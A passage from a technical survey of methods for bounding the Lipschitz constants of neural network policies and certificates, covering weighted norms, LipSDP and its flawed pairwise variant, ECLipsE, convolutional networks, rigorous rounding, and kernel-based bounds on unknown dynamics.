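The steepest slope hardly changes between four and seven layers, while the layer product grows ninefold. SeqLip, Scaman and Virmaux's improvement on the layer product, splits the network at its weight matrices, so that each activation layer sits between halves of the neighbouring matrices. It then finds the worst pattern of active neurons for each activation layer separately. This captures some of the misalignment, but the errors of the separate pieces still multiply. For layers of more than about 20 neurons, trying every pattern takes too long, so Scaman and Virmaux use a greedy search instead. Its results were within 1 percent of the exhaustive ones wherever they could compare the two. A certificate can't rely on the greedy search, because if it misses the worst pattern, the resulting number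 may be too small.

More recent measurements also show that depth matters. *The Hidden Power of Normalization Layers in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that the layer norms of a deep ReLU network and of ResNet18, an 18-layer image classifier, often rise well above 1 during training, so their product grows exponentially with depth. Kuang and colleagues studied a much shallower network, with three layers of width 100, trained to recognize handwritten digits. Its layer product is 26.78, while semidefinite programming proves a bound of 17.88. The product is at least 1.5 times the true constant, which is a small factor compared with the 100 to more than 10²⁰ that they cite from earlier work. Policies for small control problems usually have two or three hidden layers, so their factors are closer to the low end. Width also matters. When Jordan and Dimakis trained increasingly wide networks on the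 same data, the exact constant rose only a little, but the error of the fast estimates kept growing.

### Exact computation is NP-hard

Computing the smallest constant exactly would make these bounds unnecessary, but Scaman and Virmaux prove that doing so in the 2-norm is NP-hard, even for a ReLU network with a single hidden layer. This means that no algorithm can do it for every network in a time that grows only polynomially with the network's size unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

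Scaman and Virmaux's proof uses a network with one output and no offsets, whose first matrix lets every pattern of active and inactive neurons occur at some input. If σ is the vector of zeros and ones that records the pattern, each entry of the gradient is a weighted sum of the entries of σ, so the squared length of the gradient is a convex quadratic function of σ. Maximizing such a function over all patterns is a known NP-hard problem, and they show how to turn any instance of it into a network. A fast algorithm for computing Lipschitz constants would therefore also solve that problem quickly.

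The pendulum policy, with two hidden layers of 32 neurons, has up to 2⁶⁴ activation patterns, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. Computing the exact Lipschitz constant is hard in the worst case, but exact solvers finish on some small networks. For other networks, a certificate needs an upper bound that is quick to compute and not too loose.

### A network with two hidden neurons

Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, combine two inexpensive improvements on the layer product, both in the 1-norm. They illustrate them on a ReLU network with two inputs, two hidden neurons, one output and no offsets. The first matrix W₁ has rows (4, −1) and (−1, 1), and the second is W₂ = (1, 2), so the network computes

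f(x) = ReLU(4x₁ − x₂) + 2·ReLU(−x₁ + x₂).

The columns of W₁ have absolute sums 5 and 2, so its norm is 5. The norm of W₂ is 2, so the product of the layer norms is 10.

This network is small enough that we can list every pattern. For a function with one output, the smallest Lipschitz constant in the 1-norm is the largest absolute value of any entry of its gradient, over all inputs.

| Active neurons | Example input | Gradient | Largest absolute entry |
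|---|---|---|---|
| Both | (1, 2) | (2, 1) | 2 |
| First only | (1, 0) | (4, −1) | 4 |
| Second only | (0, 1) | (−2, 2) | 2 |
| Neither | (−1, −2) | (0, 0) | 0 |

The smallest constant is therefore 4. No lower number works, because moving from (1, 0) to (2, 0), a distance of 1, raises the output from 4 to 8. The layer product is two and a half times as large as this constant.

### Weighted norms

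Part of the error comes from multiplying the two layers' factors as if the same neuron were responsible for both. The first layer's factor of 5 is mostly due to the first hidden neuron, which responds to x₁ with slope 4, while the second layer's factor of 2 applies only to the second hidden neuron.

Badings and colleagues correct this by measuring each layer in a weighted 1-norm, w₁|x₁| + w₂|x₂| + …, in which neurons that matter less to the output have smaller weights. The norm of a matrix W from a layer with weights w to a layer with weights w′ is the largest value, over all columns j, of

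(w′₁|W₁ⱼ| + w′₂|W₂ⱼ| + …) / wⱼ.

Their algorithm finds the best weights in one pass from the output back to the input:

1. Give every output the weight 1 and start with the last matrix.
2. For each column, add up the absolute entries, each multiplied by the weight of its row.
3. Record the largest of these sums, K, as the layer's factor.
4. Divide each column's sum by K to get the weight of the corresponding neuron in the layer before.
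5. Repeat with the preceding matrix until none are left, then multiply the recorded factors.

In the example, the column sums of W₂ are 1 and 2, so K = 2 and the hidden neurons get the weights ½ and 1. With these weights, the column sums of W₁ are ½·4 + 1·1 = 3 and ½·1 + 1·1 = 1.5, so K = 3. The bound is 2 × 3 = 6 instead of 10.

The algorithm amounts to replacing every matrix entry by its absolute value, multiplying the matrices and taking the largest column sum. Here the product is (6, 3), so the largest column sum is 6, and a change in x₂ alone can move the output by at most 3 times as much. Badings and colleagues prove that no other weights give a smaller product of layer norms. Weighting removes the error from mismatched neurons, but it drops the signs, so it can't account for positive and negative effects that cancel.

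Rescaling the network's weights gives the same 6. Halving a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and doubling its outgoing weights leaves the function unchanged. If we do this to the first neuron, the rows of W₁ become (2, −½) and (−1, 1), W₂ becomes (2, 2), and the layer product is 3 × 2 = 6. Kuang and colleagues prove that every ReLU network can be rewritten so that its layer product is as large as one likes, so the product depends on how the weights are scaled as well as on the function. They use a numerical optimizer to search for a good scaling in the 2-norm. On the digit network, this lowered the bound from 26.78 to 21.94 in 31 seconds. The semidefinite-programming method took 4 minutes and 46 seconds to reach 17.88, so rescaling achieved more than half of the improvement in about a tenth of the time.

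### Averaged activations

The second improvement uses slope restriction. The ReLU is the average of two simpler functions,

ReLU(z) = ½z + ½|z|.

The first is linear and the second has Lipschitz constant 1. Any activation with slopes between 0 and 1 is likewise half the identity plus half of some function with Lipschitz constant 1. Badings and colleagues call such activations ½-averaged.

If we substitute this into a network with one hidden layer, the output becomes the sum of two halves. In the linear half, the two matrices are multiplied before anyone takes a norm, so positive and negative effects can cancel. The other half still needs a product of norms. The result is

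L ≤ ½(‖W₂W₁‖ + ‖W₂‖·‖W₁‖).

In the example, W₂W₁ = (2, 1), which has norm 2. With ordinary norms, the bound is ½(2 + 10) = 6, which weighting alone also gives. With weighted norms, ‖W₂W₁‖ is still 2 and the other term falls to 6, so the bound is ½(2 + 6) = 4, which is exact.

This is only partly luck. In a network with one hidden layer and one output, each path from an input through a hidden neuron to the output contributes the product of its weights to the slope when that neuron is active. For x₁ the products are 1·4 = 4 and 2·(−1) = −2. If every activation pattern can occur, the steepest slope in x₁ comes from activating only the neurons with positive products or only those with negative ones, so it is the larger of the two totals in absolute value, 4 and 2. The combined bound gives the same number, |4 − 2|/2 + (4 + 2)/2 = 4. It is exact whenever every pattern can occur and the same input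 gives the largest value in both terms. This does not contradict the hardness result, which concerns the 2-norm, where the slopes in different inputs have to be maximized together.

With more layers, every activation layer splits into two halves, so a network with n weight matrices has 2ⁿ⁻¹ terms. For three matrices they are

L ≤ ¼(‖W₃W₂W₁‖ + ‖W₃W₂‖·‖W₁‖ + ‖W₃‖·‖W₂W₁‖ + ‖W₃‖·‖W₂‖·‖W₁‖).

No term is larger than the final one, so for the same weights averaging never makes the bound worse. It improves the bound by at most a factor of 2ⁿ⁻¹, because the average always includes the final term. A network with three hidden layers has four matrices and eight terms, which a computer evaluates almost instantly. With 20 matrices there are more than half a million terms.

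### What the offsets could still contribute

None of these bounds depends on the offsets b. Kuang and colleagues construct ReLU networks with d hidden neurons whose layer product grows in proportion to d. Changing only the offsets can move the smallest Lipschitz constant of these networks from 0 to a value that also grows in proportion to d. The offsets determine whether the neurons reach their steepest slopes at the same place or far apart, so a bound that doesn't depend on them must hold for the worst case.

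The narrow spike from the background section shows the same effect. It is

252.5·ReLU(x − 0.504) − 505·ReLU(x − 0.505) + 252.5·ReLU(x − 0.506),

and its smallest constant is 252.5. The layer product is 3 × 505 = 1,515. Weighted norms lower this to 1,010, and adding averaged activations gives 505. A slope of 505 would require the second neuron to be active on its own. That never happens, because the first neuron is active wherever the second one is. If all three offsets were equal, the spike would vanish and the smallest constant would be 0, but the combined bound would still be 505.

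### Speed and tightness on control networks

Badings and colleagues need these bounds for random systems. They train a neural network as a reach-avoid supermartingale, a Lyapunov-like function whose expected decrease proves that the system reaches a target before entering an unsafe set with at least a given probability. Their grid check has a margin proportional to L_v·L_f·(L_π + 1), where L_v is now the Lipschitz constant of the certificate network. When a check fails, the program retrains both the certificate and the policy, so it must recompute their Lipschitz constants in every round.

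For comparison, they ran LipBaB, a solver that divides the problem into smaller and smaller cases. It produces a valid bound early, keeps improving it, and finds the smallest constant if given enough time. On networks with three hidden layers of 128 neurons, the combined bound took 0.2 seconds, nearly all of it spent compiling the code, and repeat runs took 0.0002 seconds. LipBaB returned its first bound after 0.5 seconds, and this was on average 40 percent larger than the combined bound. It usually needed more than 100 seconds to improve on the combined bound.

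The table below gives averages over up to ten training runs, for certificates with a target probability of 0.8. LipBaB ran for up to ten minutes on each network. The smallest Lipschitz constant is at least LipBaB's lower bound.

| Network | Combined bound | First LipBaB bound | Final LipBaB bound | LipBaB's lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy, linear system | 2.56 | 4.18 | 1.28 | 0.71 |
| Policy, pendulum | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
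| Policy, collision avoidance | 6.06 | 8.70 | 3.66 | 1.89 |
| Certificate, linear system | 39.14 | 94.86 | 56.91 | 5.63 |
| Certificate, pendulum | 10.95 | 13.90 | 9.26 | 6.91 |
| Certificate, collision avoidance | 8.05 | 9.89 | 7.43 | 6.19 |

For the policies, the combined bound is 1.6 to 2 times LipBaB's final value. For the certificate networks, whose constant scales the whole margin, LipBaB improved on the combined bound by at most 15 percent in ten minutes, and on the linear system its bound never got as low as the combined one. For that system, the smallest constant could be anywhere from 5.63 to 39.14, so the combined bound may be up to seven times too large.

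In the collision-avoidance task, LipBaB's final values would reduce the margin by a factor of about 1.6 and the number of cells in a uniform two-dimensional grid by a factor of about 2.7. A typical run has 3 to 10 rounds of checking at around 20 seconds each, so spending minutes on each network in every round would take more time than it saves. LipBaB could save time on a finished policy that needs only one check, especially in higher dimensions. In six dimensions, the same reduction in the margin would cut the number of grid cells by a factor of almost 20.

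## Semidefinite-programming bounds

The bounds in the previous section set every neuron's weight by a formula. *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues, 2019) instead optimizes the weights of all neurons in all layers together. Its method, LipSDP, is a semidefinite program, which minimizes a number while requiring that a symmetric matrix, whose entries depend linearly on the unknowns, has no positive eigenvalue. Such problems are convex, so every local minimum is also a global one. LipSDP works in the 2-norm, where the layer product multiplies the spectral norms (largest singular values) of the weight matrices.

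### From slopes to a matrix inequality

Take a ReLU network with one hidden layer and compare its outputs at two inputs x and y. Let h = x − y. The offsets cancel, so the inputs of the hidden neurons differ by p = W₁h. Their outputs differ by some vector q, and the outputs of the network by W₂q. Since the ReLU's slope between any two points lies between 0 and 1, each qᵢ lies between 0 and pᵢ, which is the same as

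qᵢ(pᵢ − qᵢ) ≥ 0.

For example, if pᵢ = 3, the inequality allows every qᵢ from 0 to 3 and excludes −1 and 4, which both give −4. For an activation with slopes between α and β, the inequality becomes (qᵢ − αpᵢ)(βpᵢ − qᵢ) ≥ 0.

The aim is to show that ‖W₂q‖² ≤ ρ‖h‖² for some number ρ, which in this section no longer stands for the activation function. Choose a weight tᵢ ≥ 0 for each neuron and suppose that

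‖W₂q‖² − ρ‖h‖² + 2t₁q₁(p₁ − q₁) + 2t₂q₂(p₂ − q₂) + … ≤ 0

for all vectors h and q. For any h and q that the network can produce, the terms with weights are zero or positive. The rest must then be zero or negative, so √ρ is a Lipschitz constant of the network.

The left-hand side is a quadratic function of h and q. Its matrix M has block rows (−ρI, W₁ᵀT) and (TW₁, W₂ᵀW₂ − 2T), where T is the diagonal matrix of the weights. The inequality holds for all h and q exactly when M has no positive eigenvalue. Since M is linear in ρ and T, finding the smallest ρ is a semidefinite program.

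### The two-neuron network again

The example network from the previous section, ReLU(4x₁ − x₂) + 2·ReLU(−x₁ + x₂), has spectral norms of about 4.30 and 2.24, so their product is about 9.62. LipSDP finds the weights t₁ = 1 and t₂ = 6.8 and the value ρ = 17. One can check this by hand, because with these numbers the left-hand side of the inequality equals

−17(h₁ − 4q₁/17 + 0.4q₂)² − 17(h₂ + q₁/17 − 0.4q₂)² − 4.16q₂².

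This is never positive, so √17 ≈ 4.12 is a Lipschitz constant. It is the smallest one, because the gradient is (4, −1), with length √17, where only the first neuron is active. The formula is zero only if q₂ = 0 and h is a multiple of (4, −1), which matches this case.

LipSDP is not exact in general. *Convex training of Lipschitz-regularized shallow neural networks* (2026) notes that its matrix inequality is sufficient for a Lipschitz bound but not necessary. Solvers can reach a given accuracy in polynomial time, while computing the smallest Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even with one hidden layer. Unless P = NP, the LipSDP bound therefore exceeds the smallest constant for some networks.

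LipSDP's bound can exceed the smallest Lipschitz constant even with three neurons. Let the rows of W₁ be three unit vectors at angles of 120 degrees to each other, and let the network add up the three ReLU outputs. Away from the boundaries where a neuron switches on or off, one or two neurons are active, and either way the gradient has length 1, so the smallest Lipschitz constant is 1. LipSDP's best weights are all 1.5, which gives ρ = 1.125 and a bound of √ρ ≈ 1.06, while the product of spectral norms is 2.12. LipSDP's bound is loose because it uses only the weighted sum of the neurons' inequalities. That sum can be positive for a vector q that violates one neuron's slope restriction if the other neurons' terms offset the violation.

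LipSDP also ignores the offsets. For the narrow spike from the background section, whose smallest Lipschitz constant is 252.5, LipSDP gives 505, the same as the combined bound from the previous section.

### More than one hidden layer

With two hidden layers, each layer has its own diagonal matrix of weights, and M has the block rows

(−ρI, W₁ᵀT₁, 0), (T₁W₁, −2T₁, W₂ᵀT₂), (0, T₂W₂, W₃ᵀW₃ − 2T₂).

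Additional layers follow the same pattern. The optimization sets all the weights together, so it can account for a direction that one layer stretches and the next shrinks. Syed and Hu show that the product of spectral norms corresponds to one choice of weights. LipSDP's optimum therefore never exceeds that product.

Fazlyab and colleagues tested LipSDP on classifiers of handwritten digits with five hidden layers. Its bounds were tighter than those of SeqLip and CPLip, which splits activations into averages like the one in the previous section and requires computation that grows exponentially with depth. They also report that the true constants were very close to ‖W₆W₅…W₁‖, which they call a lower bound. This norm is the steepest slope of the network with all neurons active, but a ReLU network may have no input that activates them all. In the earlier example with weights of 1000 and −1000,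 the norm is a million, although the network's output is always zero. LipSDP cannot prove a bound below this norm, because its matrix inequality has to cover the case in which every slope is 1. A LipSDP bound close to the norm is therefore nearly the best the method can give, but it may still be far above the smallest Lipschitz constant.

Fazlyab and colleagues offer two ways to choose the weights. LipSDP-Neuron is the version described so far, with one weight per neuron. LipSDP-Layer uses the same weight for all neurons in a layer, which leaves fewer unknowns but gives a looser bound. On the two-neuron network, the best common weight is about 3, and the bound rises from 4.12 to 5.68. The table shows their computing times for networks with one hidden layer.

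| Hidden neurons | LipSDP-Neuron | LipSDP-Layer |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5 s | 3 s |
| 1,000 | 28 s | 18 s |
| 2,000 | 201 s | 146 s |
| 3,000 | 735 s | 473 s |

Using a common weight cuts solve time by only 27 to 45 percent in these tests, because the matrix M stays the same size. Tripling the number of neurons from 1,000 to 3,000 makes LipSDP-Neuron 26 times slower, so solve time grows roughly with the cube of the number of neurons. For the pendulum policy, with two inputs and 64 hidden neurons, M has only 66 rows, so there is little reason to accept the looser bound from a common weight.

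### An error in the original method

The 2019 paper contains a third variant, LipSDP-Network, which adds a weight for every pair of neurons. It was meant to be the most accurate, but its bounds can be smaller than the true Lipschitz constant. The extra weights rely on the fact that the line through any two points on the ReLU's graph has a slope between 0 and 1, even if the points belong to different neurons. LipSDP applies this inequality to changes in the neurons' inputs and outputs, where it can fail for pairs of different neurons. How much a neuron's output changes depends on where its input started, so the changes in two neurons with different starting inputs follow different curves, even though the neurons share an activation function.

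Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020), in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds*, give a counterexample with two ReLU neurons. The input of one rises from −1.5 to 0, and its output stays at zero. The input of the other rises from 0 to 1, and its output also rises by 1. The changes in input differ by 0.5 and the changes in output by −1, a slope of −2. The expression that should never be negative is −3. (Pauli and colleagues print −2, which refutes the claim just as well.)

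The resulting bound can be far below the true Lipschitz constant. Pauli and colleagues also construct the network tanh(x + 1) − tanh(x − 1) − 0.5, which resembles a cosine and has slopes of up to about 0.93. If the pair of neurons gets a weight of 1 and the single neurons get none, M has no positive eigenvalue for any ρ > 0, so the method would accept any positive number as a Lipschitz constant. A grid check that used too low a value would have too small a margin and could certify a region that contains a trap.

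LipSDP-Neuron and LipSDP-Layer don't use the pairs and remain valid, but results that do use them need to be rechecked. Xue, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks*, report that bounds improve by at least a factor of ten as a parameter τ lets more neighbouring neurons be paired. In a footnote added after publication, they acknowledge the counterexample and say that in general only τ = 0, which allows no pairs, certifies a Lipschitz constant. The reported improvement therefore comes from settings that don't, in general, guarantee a valid bound.

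The 2026 review by Luo and colleagues still cites the faulty lemma for the set of allowed matrices T, although *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) had already restricted T to diagonal matrices because of the counterexamples. Anyone who implements LipSDP from the original formulas should keep T diagonal.

### Deeper and wider networks

For larger networks, memory becomes a problem as well as time. In *Scalable Lipschitz Estimation for CNNs*, Sulehman and Mu (2024) set a limit of 1,400 rows, counting inputs and hidden neurons, for their machine with 120 gigabytes of memory. The limit depends on the software, since Fazlyab and colleagues handled 3,000 hidden neurons with 16 gigabytes.

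The simplest remedy is to cut a deep network into pieces, bound each piece with LipSDP and multiply the bounds. Fazlyab and colleagues bounded a network with 500 hidden layers of 100 neurons this way in about 12 minutes. The pieces can run in parallel, but multiplying their bounds again leaves out how the directions of neighbouring pieces line up.

Xue and colleagues avoid this loss. Each layer interacts only with its neighbours, so most blocks of M are zero. For a matrix with this pattern, the single large condition is equivalent to a set of smaller ones, each covering two neighbouring layers. In their largest test network, with 50 layers and a width of 50, the full matrix has 2,452 rows and most of the small ones have 100. Their method, Chordal-LipSDP, gives the same bound as LipSDP and was much faster beyond about 20 layers. Most control policies have at most 10 layers, and at that depth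 it is not necessarily faster, because setting up the smaller conditions can take more time than it saves.

Xu and Sivaranjani (2024), in *ECLipsE*, go through the network one layer at a time. In the notation of Syed and Hu, the computation starts with M₁ = I. For each hidden layer k, one picks a diagonal matrix Λₖ with positive entries and computes

Mₖ₊₁ = 2Λₖ − ΛₖWₖMₖ⁻¹WₖᵀΛₖ.

Let W be the last weight matrix and M the last matrix in the sequence. If every Mₖ₊₁ is positive definite, then the largest eigenvalue of WM⁻¹Wᵀ is a valid ρ. This sequence of small tests is equivalent to the large matrix inequality. The Λₖ, which are the earlier weights T divided by ρ, still have to be chosen.

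ECLipsE chooses each Λₖ by solving a small semidefinite program that accounts for the next layer. Earlier choices can't be revised, so its bound may be slightly above LipSDP's. The two bounds agree when the network has a single hidden layer, because there is only one Λₖ to choose. ECLipsE-Fast solves no semidefinite programs and instead sets Λₖ to the identity matrix divided by the largest eigenvalue of WₖMₖ⁻¹Wₖᵀ.

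For n hidden layers of m neurons, Xu and Sivaranjani give the computational complexity as n⁴m⁴ for LipSDP, nm⁴ for ECLipsE and nm³ for ECLipsE-Fast. In their tests on random networks with 80 neurons per layer and a time limit of 15 minutes, LipSDP-Neuron failed at 30 layers and LipSDP-Layer at 50. The new methods, ECLipsE and ECLipsE-Fast, both handled 100 layers, and their bounds were very close to those of the corresponding LipSDP variants. ECLipsE scales less well with width than with depth. With 50 layers, it took more than half an hour once the width reached 300, while ECLipsE-Fast took 16 seconds at a width of 1,000.

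Syed and Hu noticed that multiplying the formula in ECLipsE-Fast by any number c between 0 and 2 still gives a valid bound, and that the original choice, c = 1, is often not the best. They also derived formulas that give each neuron its own weight, for example from the sums of absolute values in each row of WₖMₖ⁻¹Wₖᵀ. All of these bounds are valid, so one can compute them for several values of c and keep the smallest. On Xu and Sivaranjani's digit classifiers, this lowered the ECLipsE-Fast bounds by 3 to 8 percent, for example from 18.79 to 17.32. On a random network with 100 layers of 100 neurons, the bound fell from 74.57 to 67.64.

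The two-neuron network shows a larger effect of c, because its two neurons need very different weights:

| Method | Bound in the 2-norm |
|---|---|
| Product of spectral norms | 9.62 |
| ECLipsE-Fast (c = 1) | 6.94 |
| The same formula with c = 1.7 | 5.68 |
| LipSDP-Layer | 5.68 |
| LipSDP-Neuron and ECLipsE | 4.12 |
| Smallest Lipschitz constant | 4.12 |

*Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) uses ECLipsE and its faster variants to analyse feedback loops that contain deep networks, and notes that ECLipsE's memory use does not grow with depth. Kuang and colleagues still call semidefinite programming a leading efficient method for verifying Lipschitz bounds. For a policy with two or three hidden layers, the closed-form versions are mainly useful inside a training loop, and LipSDP-Neuron is usually fast enough once training is finished.

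### Convolutional networks

A policy that acts on camera images usually contains convolutional layers, which apply the same small filter at every position of the image. The ordinary weight matrix that represents such a layer is huge. *Lipschitz constant estimation for general neural network architectures using control tools* (Pauli, Gramlich and Allgöwer, 2024) uses the filter's repetition to keep the semidefinite program small.

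Their method, GLipSDP, treats the layers of a network like the time steps of a controlled system. It assigns a matrix Xₖ to each layer k and measures the difference e between two signals after that layer by eᵀXₖe. Like a Lyapunov function, this quantity must not increase from one layer to the next. It equals ρ‖h‖² at the input and the squared distance between the two outputs at the output, so √ρ is again a Lipschitz constant. For fully connected networks, they prove that the bound equals LipSDP's. For convolutional layers, they use the same matrix at every position of the image, which saves a lot of time but can loosen the bound.

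On the smallest convolutional network tested, LipSDP took more than 5,000 times as long as GLipSDP, and it ran out of memory on the larger ones. The table gives some of the results for digit classifiers.

| Network | Product of spectral norms | GLipSDP | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, a small convolutional network | 424 | 202 | 126 s |
| Two convolutional and two fully connected layers | 16.1 | 7.0 | 909 s |
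| 18-layer residual network, fully connected | 443,500 | 7,265 | 59 s |
| 18-layer residual network, convolutional | 7.8 × 10⁸ | 3.6 × 10⁸ | 98 s |

Splitting the last network into pieces and applying LipSDP to them gave a better bound, 9.8 × 10⁷, but took more than 21 hours. Either bound would make the margin of a grid check far too large to be practical. In the table, only the network with two convolutional layers has a bound small enough for the earlier grid examples.

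Sulehman and Mu propose to divide a wide convolutional layer's output into patches, bound each patch separately and combine the results as (L₁⁴ + L₂⁴ + …)^(1/4). The combined value is not safe to use in a certificate, because neighbouring patches can share inputs and the proof counts a shared input once for each patch. For example, each output of the function that maps x to (x, x) has constant 1, so the formula gives 2^(1/4) ≈ 1.19, but the function's smallest constant is √2 ≈ 1.41.

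### Using a 2-norm bound in the grid check

The grid theorem of Berkenkamp and colleagues uses distances in the 1-norm, while LipSDP bounds the policy's Lipschitz constant in the 2-norm. The conversion from the background section multiplies the LipSDP bound by √m, where m is the number of actions, regardless of the number of state variables.

Fazlyab and colleagues give a more general conversion formula, but it leaves out the factor √m when the input and output norms are both the 1-norm. The factor is necessary because the background section's matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) has a 1-norm constant √2 times its 2-norm constant. Their formula is correct if the output norm is a p-norm with p ≤ 2 and the input norm is a q-norm with q ≥ 2.

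For a policy with one action, such as the torque on a pendulum, the conversion does not increase the bound. The converted bound may still be larger than one computed directly in the 1-norm. For the two-neuron network, LipSDP gives √17 ≈ 4.12, whereas weighted norms and averaged activations gave exactly 4. Both bounds hold in the 1-norm, so one can compute both and use the smaller.

The alternative is to restate the theorem in the 2-norm. If two states are a distance r apart, their actions are at most L_π·r apart, and by Pythagoras the state-action pairs are at most √(1 + L_π²)·r apart. The combined constant becomes

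L_Δv = L_v·L_f·√(1 + L_π²) + L_v,

with all constants and the covering radius τ in the 2-norm. The assumption about the learned model's error carries over unchanged, because an error of at most βσ in the 1-norm is also at most βσ in the 2-norm.

The grid example in the section on the margin had L_v = 2, L_f = 1.1 and L_π = 4. If these values also hold in the 2-norm, the combined constant falls from 13 to about 11.1, and the covering radius of a square cell falls from its side length to 0.71 times its side length. The grid then needs about 98,000 points instead of 270,000.

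The constants usually change with the norm as well. In two dimensions, the 2-norm constant of v can be up to √2 times its 1-norm constant, and an increase that large would double the number of points to about 196,000. L_f can change in either direction. So the 2-norm isn't always better, but comparing the two takes little work once the constants are available in both norms.

### From the solver's output to a proof

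Semidefinite solvers compute with rounded numbers and stop when the conditions hold up to a tolerance. Xue and colleagues, for example, set their solver's accuracy to 10⁻⁶. The returned ρ and T can therefore violate the matrix inequality slightly, in which case √ρ is not yet a proven bound. For the two-neuron network at ρ = 17, the inequality holds only when the weights are exactly 1 and 6.8. Changing 6.8 to 6.79 gives the matrix a positive eigenvalue, which violates the inequality.

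The repair is to keep the solver's weights and recompute ρ. For one hidden layer, if 2T − W₂ᵀW₂ is positive definite, the smallest ρ that fits a given T is the largest eigenvalue of

W₁ᵀT(2T − W₂ᵀW₂)⁻¹TW₁.

If we round the example's weights to 1 and 7, we get ρ ≈ 17.013 and a bound of 4.125 instead of 4.123. For deeper networks, Syed and Hu's version of the layer-by-layer computation also gives a valid bound for any diagonal matrices that pass its tests.

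One can also keep both ρ and T and add a correction. Suppose the weights are nonnegative and the largest eigenvalue of M is at most a small ε > 0. Then the squared change in the output is at most ρ‖h‖² plus ε times the sum of ‖h‖² and the squared changes in all hidden layers. The layer product bounds those changes, so it is enough to replace ρ by

ρ + ε(1 + ‖W₁‖² + ‖W₁‖²‖W₂‖² + …),

with one term for each hidden layer. For the two-neuron network and ε = 10⁻⁶, this adds about 0.00002 to ρ. In a deep network whose hidden layers have a norm product of 20,000, the same ε adds at least 400, so there it is better to recompute ρ from the weights.

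These checks involve eigenvalues, which a computer also rounds. To rule out rounding errors, one can round ρ up slightly and test the matrix inequality in exact fractions or with interval arithmetic, which keeps guaranteed lower and upper limits for every number. This is a small computation for the pendulum policy, whose matrix has 66 rows.

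## Constants for unknown dynamics from kernels and learned models

L_π can be bounded using the policy's weights, but a real machine's dynamics have no weights from which to bound L_f, which multiplies L_π + 1 in the combined constant. Measurements alone cannot bound L_f, because the dynamics could change steeply between any two measured points. Gaussian-process methods therefore assume a limit on the complexity of the unknown part of the dynamics and derive L_f from that limit.

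### From a kernel to a Lipschitz constant

Berkenkamp and colleagues split the dynamics into f = h + g, where h is the approximate model and g is its unknown error. A Lipschitz constant for f is then L_f = L_h + L_g, where L_h follows from the model's formula. To obtain L_g, they assume that g lies in the kernel's function space with norm at most B.

This space, which mathematicians call a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, contains all weighted sums of kernel functions,

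g(z) = c₁k(z₁, z) + c₂k(z₂, z) + …,

and the limits of such sums. The squared norm ‖g‖ₖ² is the sum of cᵢcⱼk(zᵢ, zⱼ) over all pairs i, j. Functions that vary a lot over short distances have large norms.

The norm limits the slope through an inequality that Fiedler (2023), in *Lipschitz and Hölder continuity in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, describes as folklore:

|g(z) − g(z′)| ≤ ‖g‖ₖ · √(k(z, z) − 2k(z, z′) + k(z′, z′)).

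The square root is a distance between the two inputs that depends only on the kernel. For the squared-exponential kernel, k(z, z′) = a²·exp(−d²/(2ℓ²)), where d is the Euclidean distance between the inputs. The signal deviation a is the typical size of g, and the length scale ℓ is the distance over which its values stay similar. The expression under the root is then 2a²(1 − exp(−d²/(2ℓ²))). Since 1 − e⁻ᵗ is at most t, this is at most a²d²/ℓ², and so

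L_g = B·a/ℓ.

With B = 2, a = 1 and ℓ = 0.5, L_g is 4. No smaller constant works for every g with norm B, because a suitably scaled derivative of the kernel reaches this slope. The constant also holds in the 1-norm, because Euclidean distance never exceeds 1-norm distance. If several components of the next state have unknown parts, their constants add in the 1-norm.

In the earlier grid example, L_v was 2, L_f was 1.1 and L_π was 4, which gave a combined constant of 13. If 1.1 is only the constant of the approximate model and one component has an unknown error with L_g = 4, then L_f is 5.1 and the combined constant is 53. The two-dimensional grid grows from 270,000 points to about 4.5 million.

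### Which Matérn kernels work

Matérn kernels are a common alternative for less smooth functions. They have an extra parameter ν, and larger values mean smoother functions. For these kernels, the same inequality gives a finite constant exactly when ν is greater than 1, and that constant is √(ν/(ν − 1))·B·a/ℓ.

| Kernel | Lipschitz constant L_g | With B = 2, a = 1, ℓ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Matérn, ν = 1/2 | none | none |
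| Matérn, ν = 3/2 | √3·B·a/ℓ | 6.9 |
| Matérn, ν = 5/2 | √(5/3)·B·a/ℓ | 5.2 |
| Squared exponential | B·a/ℓ | 4 |

The Matérn kernel with ν = 1/2, a²·exp(−d/ℓ), is Lipschitz in each argument, but Fiedler stresses that a Lipschitz kernel does not by itself make the functions in its space Lipschitz. In one dimension, for example, this kernel's space contains functions that behave like |x|^0.75 near zero, where the slope grows without limit. Berkenkamp and colleagues exclude this case by requiring a differentiable kernel in their theory.

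### The assumption has moved to B

The formula replaces an assumption about L_f with one about B and the kernel's settings. B and the settings cannot be chosen separately, because a function's norm depends on the kernel. Suppose the true model error is a single bump, g(x) = exp(−2x²), whose steepest slope is about 1.21. The table shows the smallest valid B for squared-exponential kernels with a = 1.

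| Length scale ℓ | Smallest valid B | Resulting L_g |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.23 | 4.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 2.0 |
| 0.6 | 1.06 | 1.8 |
| 0.7 | 1.89 | 2.7 |
| 0.71 or more | none | none |

A length scale that is too short more than doubles the constant. A slightly too long one puts the bump outside the function space, so no B is valid, even though g is the same smooth function in both cases. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) warn of this mismatch in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*. It can occur even with the right type of kernel.

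They also looked for ways to derive B from what engineers know about a system and found none that work in realistic cases. The norm has many equivalent descriptions, for example as an energy that penalizes high frequencies, but none gives a way to turn practical knowledge into a number. Methods that evaluate the function at finitely many points give lower bounds on the norm, whereas a certificate needs an upper bound. An earlier paper, *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression* (2021), rounds the true norm of 2 up to 3 in its worked example, which is possible only because the example's function is known.

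An invalid B does double damage in the method of Berkenkamp and colleagues. Besides L_g, it affects the width of the confidence intervals, since their theory sets

β = B + 4·(noise level)·√(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ)),

where γ is the most information that the measurements could provide about g.

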